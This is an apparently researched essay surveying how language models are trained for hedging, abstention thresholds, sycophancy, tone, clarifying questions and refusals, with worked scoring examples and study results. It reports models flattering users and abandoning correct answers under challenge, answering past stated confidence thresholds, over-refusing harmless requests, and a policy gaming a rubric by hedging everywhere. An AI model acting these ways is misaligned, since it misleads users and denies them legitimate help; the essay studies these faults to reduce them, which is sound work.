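For hedging and abstention, a developer can reduce the context to one number. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that test questions should state how confident a model has to be before it answers. The instructions give a threshold t and a matching score: 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know", and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

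p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so a model that wants the highest score should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. The table gives the average score for answering, for the model that is 60% sure of 1864 and for one that is 99% sure:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 60% sure | 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
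| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.90 |

(The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2; it should be 0.75/0.25 = 3.) The less certain model should say 1864 at t = 0.5, which might suit the quiz, and say that it doesn't know at t = 0.9, which is closer to what the plaque requires. The better-informed model should answer in both cases.

The rule doesn't cover hedged answers, but we can add them. Suppose a hedged right answer earns half a point and a hedged wrong answer loses a ninth as many points as a plain wrong one, which agrees with OpenAI's ranking of outcomes. At t = 0.5, the model should abstain below 18% confidence, hedge between 18% and 64%, and answer plainly above that. At t = 0.9, it should hedge only between 67% and 94%. A model that is 60% sure should therefore write "I think it was 1864" at t = 0.5 and decline to give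 a year at t = 0.9. The exact cut-offs depend on the invented scores, but a similar shift follows whenever the penalty for mistakes rises.

### Do models follow a stated threshold?

In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. They used an equivalent score, in which abstaining earns t points and a wrong answer earns nothing. All four models abstained more as t rose. But when t was 0.75 or 0.9, each scored lower than a model that never answers, because they still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

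Smaller open models responded to being offered the option to abstain, but hardly to the stakes set by the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase in threshold lowered abstention by 5.5 points, when it should have raised it.

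The models might have ignored the threshold because they couldn't estimate their own chance of being right. To check this, Moon put that chance in the prompt and asked the model whether to give its answer or abstain. The average score was 0.04, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying the rule. Some models may have trusted their own estimate over the one supplied, but the OLMo 3 models relied heavily on the supplied figure, so the result suggests that they failed to apply the rule.

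### Training one model for many thresholds

Moon then tried constructed data, using OLMo 3 7B and about 2,300 trivia questions. Each question appeared under four instructions: no rule, never abstain, a threshold of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.9. Under a threshold, the demonstration gave the model's own answer if its measured confidence was high enough and "I don't know" otherwise. The same question could therefore have different right replies under different prompts.

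The trained model answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 0.5 and none at 0.9, but only 17% at 0.3, a threshold not used in training. A model that followed the rule would have answered more questions at 0.3 than at 0.5. A second version, trained at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, did better, answering 64% of questions at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, which was not among its training thresholds. This version also had 50% more training examples and came from a single run, so the extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement.

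When the prompt also said "Keep your reply to a few words", both versions went back to answering about 93% of the questions at a threshold of 0.75. None of the demonstrations had shown that a request for brevity leaves the threshold unchanged. Teaching a boundary therefore requires examples in which irrelevant parts of the prompt vary while the right reply stays the same, as well as examples in which the relevant part varies.

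Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations for each threshold t, because the reward can depend on the t in the prompt. Earlier attempts still produced models that ignored the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of replies. Suppose that 12 of 16 replies are wrong and 4 abstain. Each wrong reply gets −1 at t = 0.5 and −9 at t = 0.9. After the division, an abstention has an advantage of 1.73 and a wrong reply −0.58 in both cases, so the larger penalty has no effect. The same happens in every group with only two different rewards, and most groups had only one or two.

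To fix this, they subtract the group's average but don't divide. Abstaining then has an advantage of 0.75 at t = 0.5 and 6.75 at t = 0.9. Because such large values can make training unstable, they also multiply all rewards by (1 − t)^b and gradually raise b from 0 to 1. This doesn't change which reply is best, because every reward for a prompt is multiplied by the same positive number.

They trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions with thresholds spread between 0 and 0.9. On eight test sets, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstention from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. A model trained by the earlier method barely changed as the threshold rose. The improvement is clear, but 81% is still below the 90% required in the prompt. The results also don't show whether reinforcement learning suits boundaries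 better than demonstrations do, because Moon's experiments used a different model, far fewer questions and only a few thresholds.

A program can instead compare the threshold with a confidence estimate, which keeps the threshold out of the model's training. Moon measured confidence much as Chaudhry and colleagues did, from the model's corrected judgements of its own answers, and withheld any answer whose confidence fell below the threshold. The models then answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions at thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Raising the threshold can never increase the number of questions answered with such a filter, but the filter's accuracy depends on the correction. The filtered answers at 0.75 scored worse than never answering when a correction fitted to TriviaQA was applied to PopQA, a set with many obscure subjects.

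Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold. The person ordering the plaque mentions an engraver but doesn't specify a threshold of 90%, so someone or something still has to infer the stakes from the situation, which takes judgement that a scoring rule can't supply.

### Written rules graded by a model

Developers can write down how a model should respond in each situation and have a language model check replies against those instructions. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a model compares responses according to written principles, and its choices become training data for a reward model. Mu and colleagues object that principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leave the definition of harm to the grading model, whereas a deployed product needs detailed policies.

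Their rule-based rewards split a policy into propositions that are either true or false of a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "uses judgmental language". A language model estimates the probability that each one is true. The reward for a response c to a prompt p is

R(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ w_i φ_i(p, c)

where R_rm is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, the φ_i are features computed from those probabilities, and the w_i are weights. The context enters because the policy first assigns each request to one of three types: refuse briefly, decline with sympathy, or comply. Refusing counts in a reply's favour under the first type and against it under the third.

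The method also uses constructed data. To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write replies of known quality to each prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with flaws such as a judgmental tone, and a reply containing the forbidden content. They labelled only 518 replies by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. The reinforcement learning prompts included safe requests close to the boundary, such as requests to classify a harmful text rather than write one.

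The trained model scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for one trained on helpfulness alone. It was about as safe as the model trained on human labels but refused far fewer safe requests. Mu and colleagues took the policy as given, so the score doesn't measure whether the policy itself is right about which requests to refuse.

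The same formula could correct a reward model that penalises hedging. Suppose the hedged reply's ordinary score is 0.41 lower than the unhedged reply's, and the developer adds the proposition "names the detail that is doubtful" with a weight of 1 whenever the reader will rely on the answer. If the grader assigns the proposition a probability of 0.95 for the hedged reply and 0.05 for the unhedged one, the hedged reply gains 0.9 relative to the other and scores 0.49 higher overall. For prompts that invite a guess, the weight is zero, so the unhedged reply still scores higher.

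This works only with a capable grader. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the hedged reply would gain only 0.2 and lose by 0.21. In the OpenAI experiments, average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest.

Rubric and checklist rewards, which became common in 2025 and 2026, take this approach further by using criteria written for each prompt. A model grades the reply on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For the carer's question, the list might ask whether the reply gives a dose only with a source, mentions the prescription label and avoids unrelated warnings. The novelist's question would have a different list. Writing thousands of lists by hand is impractical, so a model often drafts them, and the reward then depends on that model's judgement of which behaviour is right for each prompt.

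### Does a rubric bring back the problem of specification?

Developers use learned judges because they can't write the behaviour down, but writing a rubric requires them to do just that. One could argue that if the rubric captured everything that matters about a good hedge, they could give it to a capable model, have that model write demonstrations, and skip the reward. Mu and colleagues claim success only for well-specified policies.

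But a rubric has to do less than a set of instructions for writing the reply, because it only has to help a judge tell better replies from worse ones. A grader can answer "Does the reply say which detail is doubtful?" about thousands of different sentences that the developer never had to think of. The policy finds the wording, and the grader supplies the ordinary understanding of language that the criterion depends on. The OpenAI formula also includes the helpfulness score in the sum, so qualities that nobody listed can still affect the reward. Mu and colleagues observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than when they rate a reply against a long written policy.

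This argument is convincing about how a policy should hedge, but less so about where. A policy can satisfy the criterion about doubtful details by questioning some detail in every reply, including dates it reliably gets right. A grader that sees only the text can't detect this unless it is also given a measure of the policy's confidence. The developer still has to specify which situations call for caution, and a situation missing from the rubric is treated like the nearest one listed.

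A developer can measure how much a rubric leaves out by having judges compare pairs of replies without the rubric, then having the grader score the same replies with it. If two judges agree on 85% of the pairs and the grader agrees with a judge on 83%, the rubric covers nearly everything the judges can reliably see. If the grader agrees on only 65%, the judges are responding to something the rubric lacks, and a reward model trained on their choices may be able to learn it. The pairs should include the same replies under both the quiz prompt and the plaque prompt, because a grader can agree with judges on most ordinary prompts and still fail to change its preference when the situation changes.

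## Sycophancy, tone, clarifying questions and refusals

In the evidence on hedging, human comparisons were better suited to judging how a model words a hedge than when it should hedge, because the right timing depends on what the model knows. People face different demands when they write or judge examples of sycophancy, tone, clarifying questions and refusals, so a method that works for hedging may fail for these behaviours.

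Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or honest advice. Suppose a model correctly says that the Clifton Suspension Bridge opened in 1864, and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" A sycophantic model apologises and gives another year.

### What people reward when the user is wrong

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, put that challenge to five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. To find out whether people's preferences encourage this, they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from an Anthropic preference dataset using 23 features, then predicted the labellers' choices from these. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Labellers also favoured truthful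 responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

As with hedging, strong optimisation can turn a mild preference into a large change in behaviour. If labellers choose the agreeable response 56% of the time and nothing else in the reward counteracts this preference, training at β = 0.1 would raise wrongful agreement from 20% of replies to about 74%.

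Other features that a preference model rewards can counteract sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 samples, the chosen answers followed users' mistaken beliefs less often than unselected ones. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model increasingly adjusted its feedback to what users hoped to hear. It was already somewhat sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

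The preference model did worst where the truth was hard to check. In a test of 266 common misconceptions, it preferred a persuasive sycophantic reply to a bare correction 95% of the time, though the sycophantic reply was also more detailed. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, the same weakness that makes labellers poor judges of when to hedge.

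Agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated the two cases. They had a language model grade how far each response in three preference datasets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one:

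| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers playing the user) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes from real users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Whether human preference data rewards flattery therefore depends on who judges, what they read and what question they answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a dataset full of valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons, but a model trained on it may still learn to agree in general. A developer would then need comparisons in which the user is wrong, just as training a model to hedge requires both cases where hedging is appropriate and cases where it isn't.

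### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update four days later. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

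A thumbs-up comes from the person the model has flattered, whereas Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers judged responses to other people's misconceptions. OpenAI's general tests and a trial with a small number of users gave good results. A few expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model.

The account is a company's early assessment of its own product, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly criticises earlier research for rarely separating the effect of the reward from that of the algorithm that optimises it. OpenAI continued to use rewards afterwards. For GPT-5, it scored responses for sycophancy and used that score as a reward signal, according to a passage from the system card quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

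### Sycophancy from constructed pairs

Sycophancy can also arise before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After SFT alone, the models were on average about as sycophantic as they were after full training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four.

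Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, seem to contradict this. They asked factual questions, challenged the model's correct answers, and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. For OLMo 3 7B, one of the models in Yang and colleagues' study, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. The two studies disagree mostly about the size of the increase. On a similar test, Yang and colleagues also found that the rate rose for OLMo 3, from 60.5% to 63.8%, and both groups found that sycophancy fell during DPO for Tülu 3, another open model. The studies used different questions and challenges, which may explain the gap in the figures.

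Blank and colleagues traced most of the increase to constructed preference pairs. For about half of OLMo 3's pairs, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote the preferred response and a tiny one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote the rejected response. The developers assumed that the large model's response was better, so nobody compared the two.

Such a rule rewards everything that distinguishes the two writers. Suppose that writer C always wins and writer R always loses. Given two responses y₁ and y₂, one from each, the probability that C wrote y₁ is

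p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂) p_R(y₁)] = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with r as the reward. Any habit more common in C than in R earns a positive reward, whether or not the developer wanted it. Qwen3-32B gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of writers, the log ratio of the writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

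A developer who read the pairs would have found nothing wrong. Only 11 examples in the OLMo 3 preference dataset contained a factual correction from the user, and the preferred response didn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Removing up to 60,000 suspect examples barely helped.

The experiment also compares imitation and preference training on the same material, which few studies do. SFT on the preferred responses raised sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO, while six other methods that contrast good and bad responses raised it at least as much as DPO. Contrast is useful when the two responses differ in the intended way, but it also teaches accidental differences more strongly than imitation does. If one model writes all the hedged answers and another writes all the plain ones, training on those pairs could therefore teach habits unrelated to hedging.

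### Constructed data as a remedy

For claims with known answers, a program can write good demonstrations of resisting a user's opinion. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned labelled sentences from 17 public datasets into true or false statements, such as "'this movie is great' expresses positive sentiment". A template added a fictional professor who agreed or disagreed with the statement at random, and the demonstration gave the correct answer. Because the professor's opinion was unrelated to the correct answer, the model could not lower its loss by following it.

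After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on this data, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often on questions of opinion. Before fine-tuning, the models also agreed with absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, when the user endorsed them. Afterwards, the larger models rejected nearly all of these, although the training data contained no arithmetic.

The method worked only when the models could already judge the training claims correctly. Wei and colleagues removed every claim that a model misjudged when no user opinion was present. Without this filter, a 62-billion-parameter model behaved erratically, since the labels are effectively random for a model that can't distinguish true claims from false ones. Even with the filter, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, ended up agreeing with every false sum, perhaps because it had passed the filter by guessing correctly.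 Demonstrations against sycophancy therefore have to match the model's knowledge, as demonstrations of hedging do.

Examples of good personal advice are harder to build because there is often no reference answer. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic then built synthetic training data from the kinds of relationship conversation in which Claude was most likely to be sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7, trained with this data, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and it also improved in other areas. The two models may differ in other ways, so the data may not explain all of the improvement.

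### When plain imitation falls short

A larger search for remedies suggests that SFT has limits here. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and run training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and concealing uncertainty. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor, and the agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

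For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In a separate experiment on Qwen3.5-2B, Chen and colleagues restricted what the agents could use. The table shows how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the best method closed, overall and on two of the tests:

| Permitted training | Overall | Feedback on users' work | Personal conflicts |
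|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on existing public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| SFT on any data the agents could build | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus a KL term | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Any method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |

The overall figure is a geometric mean, so one poor result pulls it down sharply. SFT greatly improved the model's feedback but hardly changed its judgements of people's conduct in personal conflicts. The KL term trains the model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, so the model learns from the copy's whole distribution over answers rather than from one sampled answer. The copy can, for example, be given the question without the user's opinion. The best unrestricted method also adjusted the copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic.

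These results do not support a learned reward model over constructed data, because the best-performing methods still trained the model towards its own outputs. They do suggest that the choice of loss can matter more than further work on the examples. Chen and colleagues ran each condition once, on one small model, and did not check whether the ranking held on a fresh test.

Training on preference pairs doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour on personal advice either. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), a version of Qwen3-8B trained with DPO learned to rank the responses in its training pairs, but on one set of advice questions it did not endorse users' actions at the intended rate. In Razin and colleagues' route puzzle, too, learning to rank responses did not ensure that the model wrote the right ones.

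Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as sycophancy in a personal conversation. *ELEPHANT* (2025) found that preferred responses to requests for advice contained more emotional validation and indirect language than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the ELEPHANT test counts acknowledging someone's feelings as a sign of sycophancy. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed that test, but most failed the FIGS measure of appropriate validation. A developer who trained against the wrong measure could make a model less kind as well as less flattering.

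### Tone and character

Constructed data has an advantage for training tone because people recognise tone quickly and a competent writer can usually produce it. Language models can also imitate many styles on request, and context distillation can make a prompted style the default, so it is seldom an obstacle that a model rarely uses the desired tone unprompted.

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three open models 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones. They combined Constitutional AI with synthetic texts in which the model reflects on its own character. They report that this shaped the models more effectively than system prompts or direct changes to internal activations. Those comparisons don't show whether a reward model trained on people's preferences would have done better. Constitutional AI can itself involve learned judgements,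 so the method is also not a pure test of constructed data.

Choosing a tone is often harder than training a model to use it. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that no single default personality could suit them all. Pooling comparisons from people with different tastes could produce a compromise that few of them like, as it did with the simulated coffee drinkers. A developer can avoid this by choosing a few distinct styles and building examples of each.

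Training a model's tone can also change what it says. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warm made them less accurate and more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a related effect with rubrics. They chose 20 values likely to mislead a judge, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained Llama 3.2 3B against rubrics that either stressed or played down each value. Stressing the values raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points relative to playing them down. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

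Both training methods can have this problem, because a warm demonstration may also agree too readily. Matched examples offer some protection. For example, a developer can write two equally warm replies to a user with a bad business plan, one praising the plan and one explaining its flaw, and train the model to prefer the second. To judge finer points of style, people can compare replies with the same content, just as they can compare hedges that express the same confidence.

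### Clarifying questions

Suppose a user asks when "the suspension bridge" opened. The answer is 1864 if they mean the Clifton bridge and 1826 if they mean the Menai bridge in Wales. The difficulty is again in deciding when to ask "Which bridge do you mean?", not in writing the question, because an assistant that questions every request is tiresome.

A short calculation shows what the decision depends on. Let p be the chance that the most likely reading is the right one, q the chance of a good answer after the user clarifies, and c the cost to the user of the extra exchange, measured on a scale where a good answer is worth 1. Asking is better when

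q − c > p

With q = 0.95 and c = 0.1, the model should ask whenever p is below 0.85. If 60% of such users mean the Clifton bridge, asking is worth 0.85 and answering is worth 0.60. For a user in a hurry, c might be 0.4, which reduces the value of asking to 0.55. The model should then answer straight away, perhaps naming the bridge it has assumed.

Ordinary comparisons mostly miss the benefit of a clarifying question, because it appears only in the next exchange. A judge comparing "1864" with "Which bridge do you mean?" sees only one answer, and if the judge happened to think of the Clifton bridge, that answer looks perfect. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) therefore bases preferences on two turns of conversation, with simulated users supplying the replies. Models trained on these preferences answered questions better than models trained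 on single-turn labels, and they could learn to ask only when it was worthwhile.

This fits the evidence on hedging, where labels had to reflect whether the answer was right, not just how the reply looked. But the experiment compares two kinds of preference label, so it doesn't show that preference training beats SFT on well-placed questions. Constructed data may suit clarifying questions better than it suits hedging, because the ambiguity is often visible in the prompt. A developer could delete the detail that makes a request clear, then pair the original request with a direct answer and the shortened one with a question. Those examples would teach the model to notice missing details, but not how much delay a particular user will tolerate. Simulated users may also misjudge that tolerance, because real users can leave.

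### Refusals

Refusals of plainly harmful requests are easy to demonstrate and judge, and a short standard reply is often good enough, so a modest amount of constructed data can have a large effect. In Chen and colleagues' search, the median method against jailbreaks used about 900 training examples.

They also asked an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 5, to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on all ten faults at once. The agent could create data but not change the training method. Its best dataset had about 2,400 examples, drawn from simple templates and public sources. The model trained on it scored 65% on an automated audit, while the released Opus 4.8 scored 72%. Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, though for much broader purposes. The early version of Opus had already received some supervised safety training, and the agent chose the dataset by its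 audit score, so 2,400 examples would probably not be enough to train such behaviour from scratch.

The price of effective refusal training is often needless refusals. When the agents had to improve only one jailbreak test, the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected for refusing too many harmless requests looked by far the best:

| Test | Gap closed by accepted methods | Gap closed by methods rejected for over-refusal |
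|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

The worst of the rejected models complied with only 6% of harmless requests. The same trade-off appeared when agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, an open model, to correct ten faults at once. The best submission that refused no more harmless requests than the original model scored 21.6, while the best overall scored 48.0. Of 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the check for over-refusal. Chen and colleagues point out that a better method might avoid the trade-off, since the 21.6 reflects only a week of searching.

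The choice of method matters more near the boundary. For both jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the fault closest to poor hedging, the agents began mostly with SFT and switched to preference optimisation about halfway through, once it scored better. The switch is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' experiment, in which SFT left Llama too ready to refuse. But the agents chose their methods from the existing literature and rarely tried reinforcement learning within their 30 minutes, so the search provides little evidence about learned reward models. Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards remain better evidence that a reward can improve safety without many needless refusals.

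Another approach, *consistency training*, teaches a model to give the response it gives to a plain prompt even when the prompt includes an irrelevant addition, such as a jailbreak or a user's opinion. If the model already refuses the plain request, nobody has to write a new refusal, and the targets can be regenerated as the model changes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compared two versions and found that training on the model's replies gave stronger protection against jailbreaks, while training on its internal activations had almost no effect on how often it refused harmless requests. The method relies on the plain response being right, and Chen and colleagues cite work by Africa and Mani showing that it can also entrench existing faults.

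### The behaviours compared

The default rate in this table is the rate of the wanted behaviour. An asterisk marks a method with limited evidence, either because few experiments have tested it or because the experiments did not compare it directly with the alternative.

| Behaviour | Can people demonstrate it? | Can people judge it? | Default rate | Boundary | Better-supported method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
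| Hedging: wording | Yes, though stock phrases are clumsy | Yes | Varies; a prompt can raise it | Gradual | Comparisons of replies with equal confidence* |
| Hedging: timing | Only after measuring what the model knows | Only with the right answer to hand | Varies widely | Sharp once someone sets a threshold | Matched demonstrations, then a reward based on correctness |
| Resisting a user's false claim | Yes, by template, if the model knows the truth | Unreliably when the claim is hard to check | Usually high enough to sample | Sharp | Constructed data, preferably with a loss that goes beyond plain SFT |
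| Honest personal advice | With difficulty | Partly; they disagree about warmth | Fairly high in recent models | Blurred | Constructed data aimed at known weak spots* |
| Tone and character | Yes | Yes, but tastes differ | High with a suitable prompt | Gradual | Constructed data for a chosen style* |
| Clarifying questions | The wording, yes; the timing, partly | Only after seeing the next turn | Not well measured | Depends on the cost of asking | Preferences based on later turns* |
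| Refusing plainly harmful requests | Yes | Yes | High in trained assistants, lower under jailbreaks | Sharp | A modest set of constructed examples |
| Refusing only when necessary | Yes, given a clear policy | Yes in clear cases; disputed in others | Varies between models | Sharp but easy to misplace | Preference pairs or rule-based rewards that include safe look-alikes |

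## How to compare the two approaches fairly

InstructGPT's advantage over SFT shows why the two approaches are hard to compare. In Ouyang and colleagues' tests, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of an SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time. This is strong evidence that the whole training procedure works, but the procedure added much more than a reward, so the result doesn't isolate the reward's effect.

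### What InstructGPT's reward-model stage added

InstructGPT used the SFT model's roughly 13,000 demonstrations plus rankings for 33,000 prompts, which gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million preference pairs. Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 4.9 for the SFT model, and included extra updates on ordinary pre-training text. The additional human work and computation could therefore explain part of InstructGPT's 73% win rate over the SFT model.

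The SFT baseline also had some help from the comparisons, because Ouyang and colleagues chose its final version by reward-model score. But they didn't include the obvious matched baseline, a model fine-tuned on the top-ranked response to each of the 33,000 prompts. That would have used the same labels, and much of the same information, without a reward model or reinforcement learning.

Giving both methods the same number of examples would not have made the test fair either. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. These models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT model, which was trained on far fewer examples, but these resembled the test prompts.

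### What to hold fixed

A claim that one method is better needs at least seven things to be equal:

- **Prompts.** If the demonstrations cover easy questions and the comparisons cover hard ones, the experiment partly tests difficulty.
- **Label source.** The same people or program should label the data for both methods, with the same instructions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility. Different instructions could have produced the opposite fault with the same algorithm.
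- **Annotation cost.** Writing a good response usually takes longer than choosing between two, so equal counts can hide unequal spending.
- **Starting model.** Both methods should start from the same weights, including any warm-up on demonstrations.
- **Training steps.** Researchers should match the computation as well, or report it.
- **Sampling at test time.** Best-of-10 in Cheng and colleagues' experiment drew ten responses per question, while SFT drew one.
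- **Tuning effort.** Suppose that chance moves each result by about one percentage point. The best of four equally good settings will then look about one point better than it is. Each method should get the same number of trials, and the team should choose settings on different questions from those in the final test.

"The same data" can also mean several things when one method generates its own data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) matched SFT data to a reinforcement learning run on mathematics problems in three ways, any of which a researcher could reasonably call fair. Matching the number of problems the model could solve gave about 10,000 examples. Matching the correct solutions seen during the run gave 39,623. Matching all the solutions added 98,641 wrong ones, which made the largest dataset about 14 times the size of the smallest.

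### Crossing the signal with the source of the responses

A factorial design tests every combination of two factors, in this case the signal (imitation or comparison) and the source of the responses (on-policy or outside). For each question, the team collects a pair of responses from the model in training and a second pair from another model, and the same judges mark the better response in each pair.

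| | Outside responses | On-policy responses |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | A: SFT on the preferred response | B: SFT on the preferred response |
| Comparison | C: DPO on both responses | D: DPO on both responses |

A is the baseline. Comparing A with B isolates the benefit of training on the model's own text, and comparing A with C isolates the benefit of showing the model the rejected response. D shows whether the two benefits are additive. All four cells use the same number of labels from the same judges.

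Suppose that the trained models state 30% of their doubtful answers without a hedge in cell A, 24% in B, 27% in C and 15% in D. Comparison alone (C) lowers the rate by 3 percentage points and on-policy text alone (B) lowers it by 6. Combining the two (D) lowers it by another 6 points beyond the sum of their separate effects. Someone who compared only A and D would wrongly attribute the whole 15-point drop to the comparison signal. If Lambert is right that preference data works best when it comes from the model being trained, we should expect this kind of extra effect from combining them.

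Existing experiments fill in parts of the table. Blank and colleagues compared A with C by testing SFT and DPO on the same pairs. Swamy and colleagues held the optimiser and the human labels fixed and changed only the pairs. This is close to comparing C with D, except that a reward model labelled the on-policy pairs.

### Fine-tuning on the reward model's own choices

None of the four cells uses a separate reward model, so the design needs two more arms. The team trains one reward model on the on-policy pairs from cell D, and both arms use it. One arm samples, say, 16 responses to each prompt and uses the highest-scoring one for SFT. The other runs reinforcement learning with the same prompts and the same number of samples.

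Comparisons omit the SFT arm more often than any other baseline. If it does as well as reinforcement learning, the reward model was useful because it selected good training data. If it also beats cell B, the reward model has generalised from the judges' labels to responses the judges never saw.

The closest test so far, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), used a program instead of a learned reward model to judge responses. It compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own responses that pass a check. Both methods trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting task. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and success criterion before any training run. GRPO scored 10.9 percentage points higher on a curated set of prompts. On two other sets, where both methods also used the same number of samples, it scored 8.4 and 9.2 points higher. Repeating the sampling and fine-tuning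 three times closed about 30% of the 10.9-point gap.

Reinforcement learning therefore added something beyond good data here. But the researchers added the comparisons on the other two sets after seeing test results, and they did only three training runs per arm. Counting also has exact answers, whereas a learned reward model makes errors. GRPO may exploit these errors more than a single round of SFT does, so its advantage could be smaller or even reversed for hedging.

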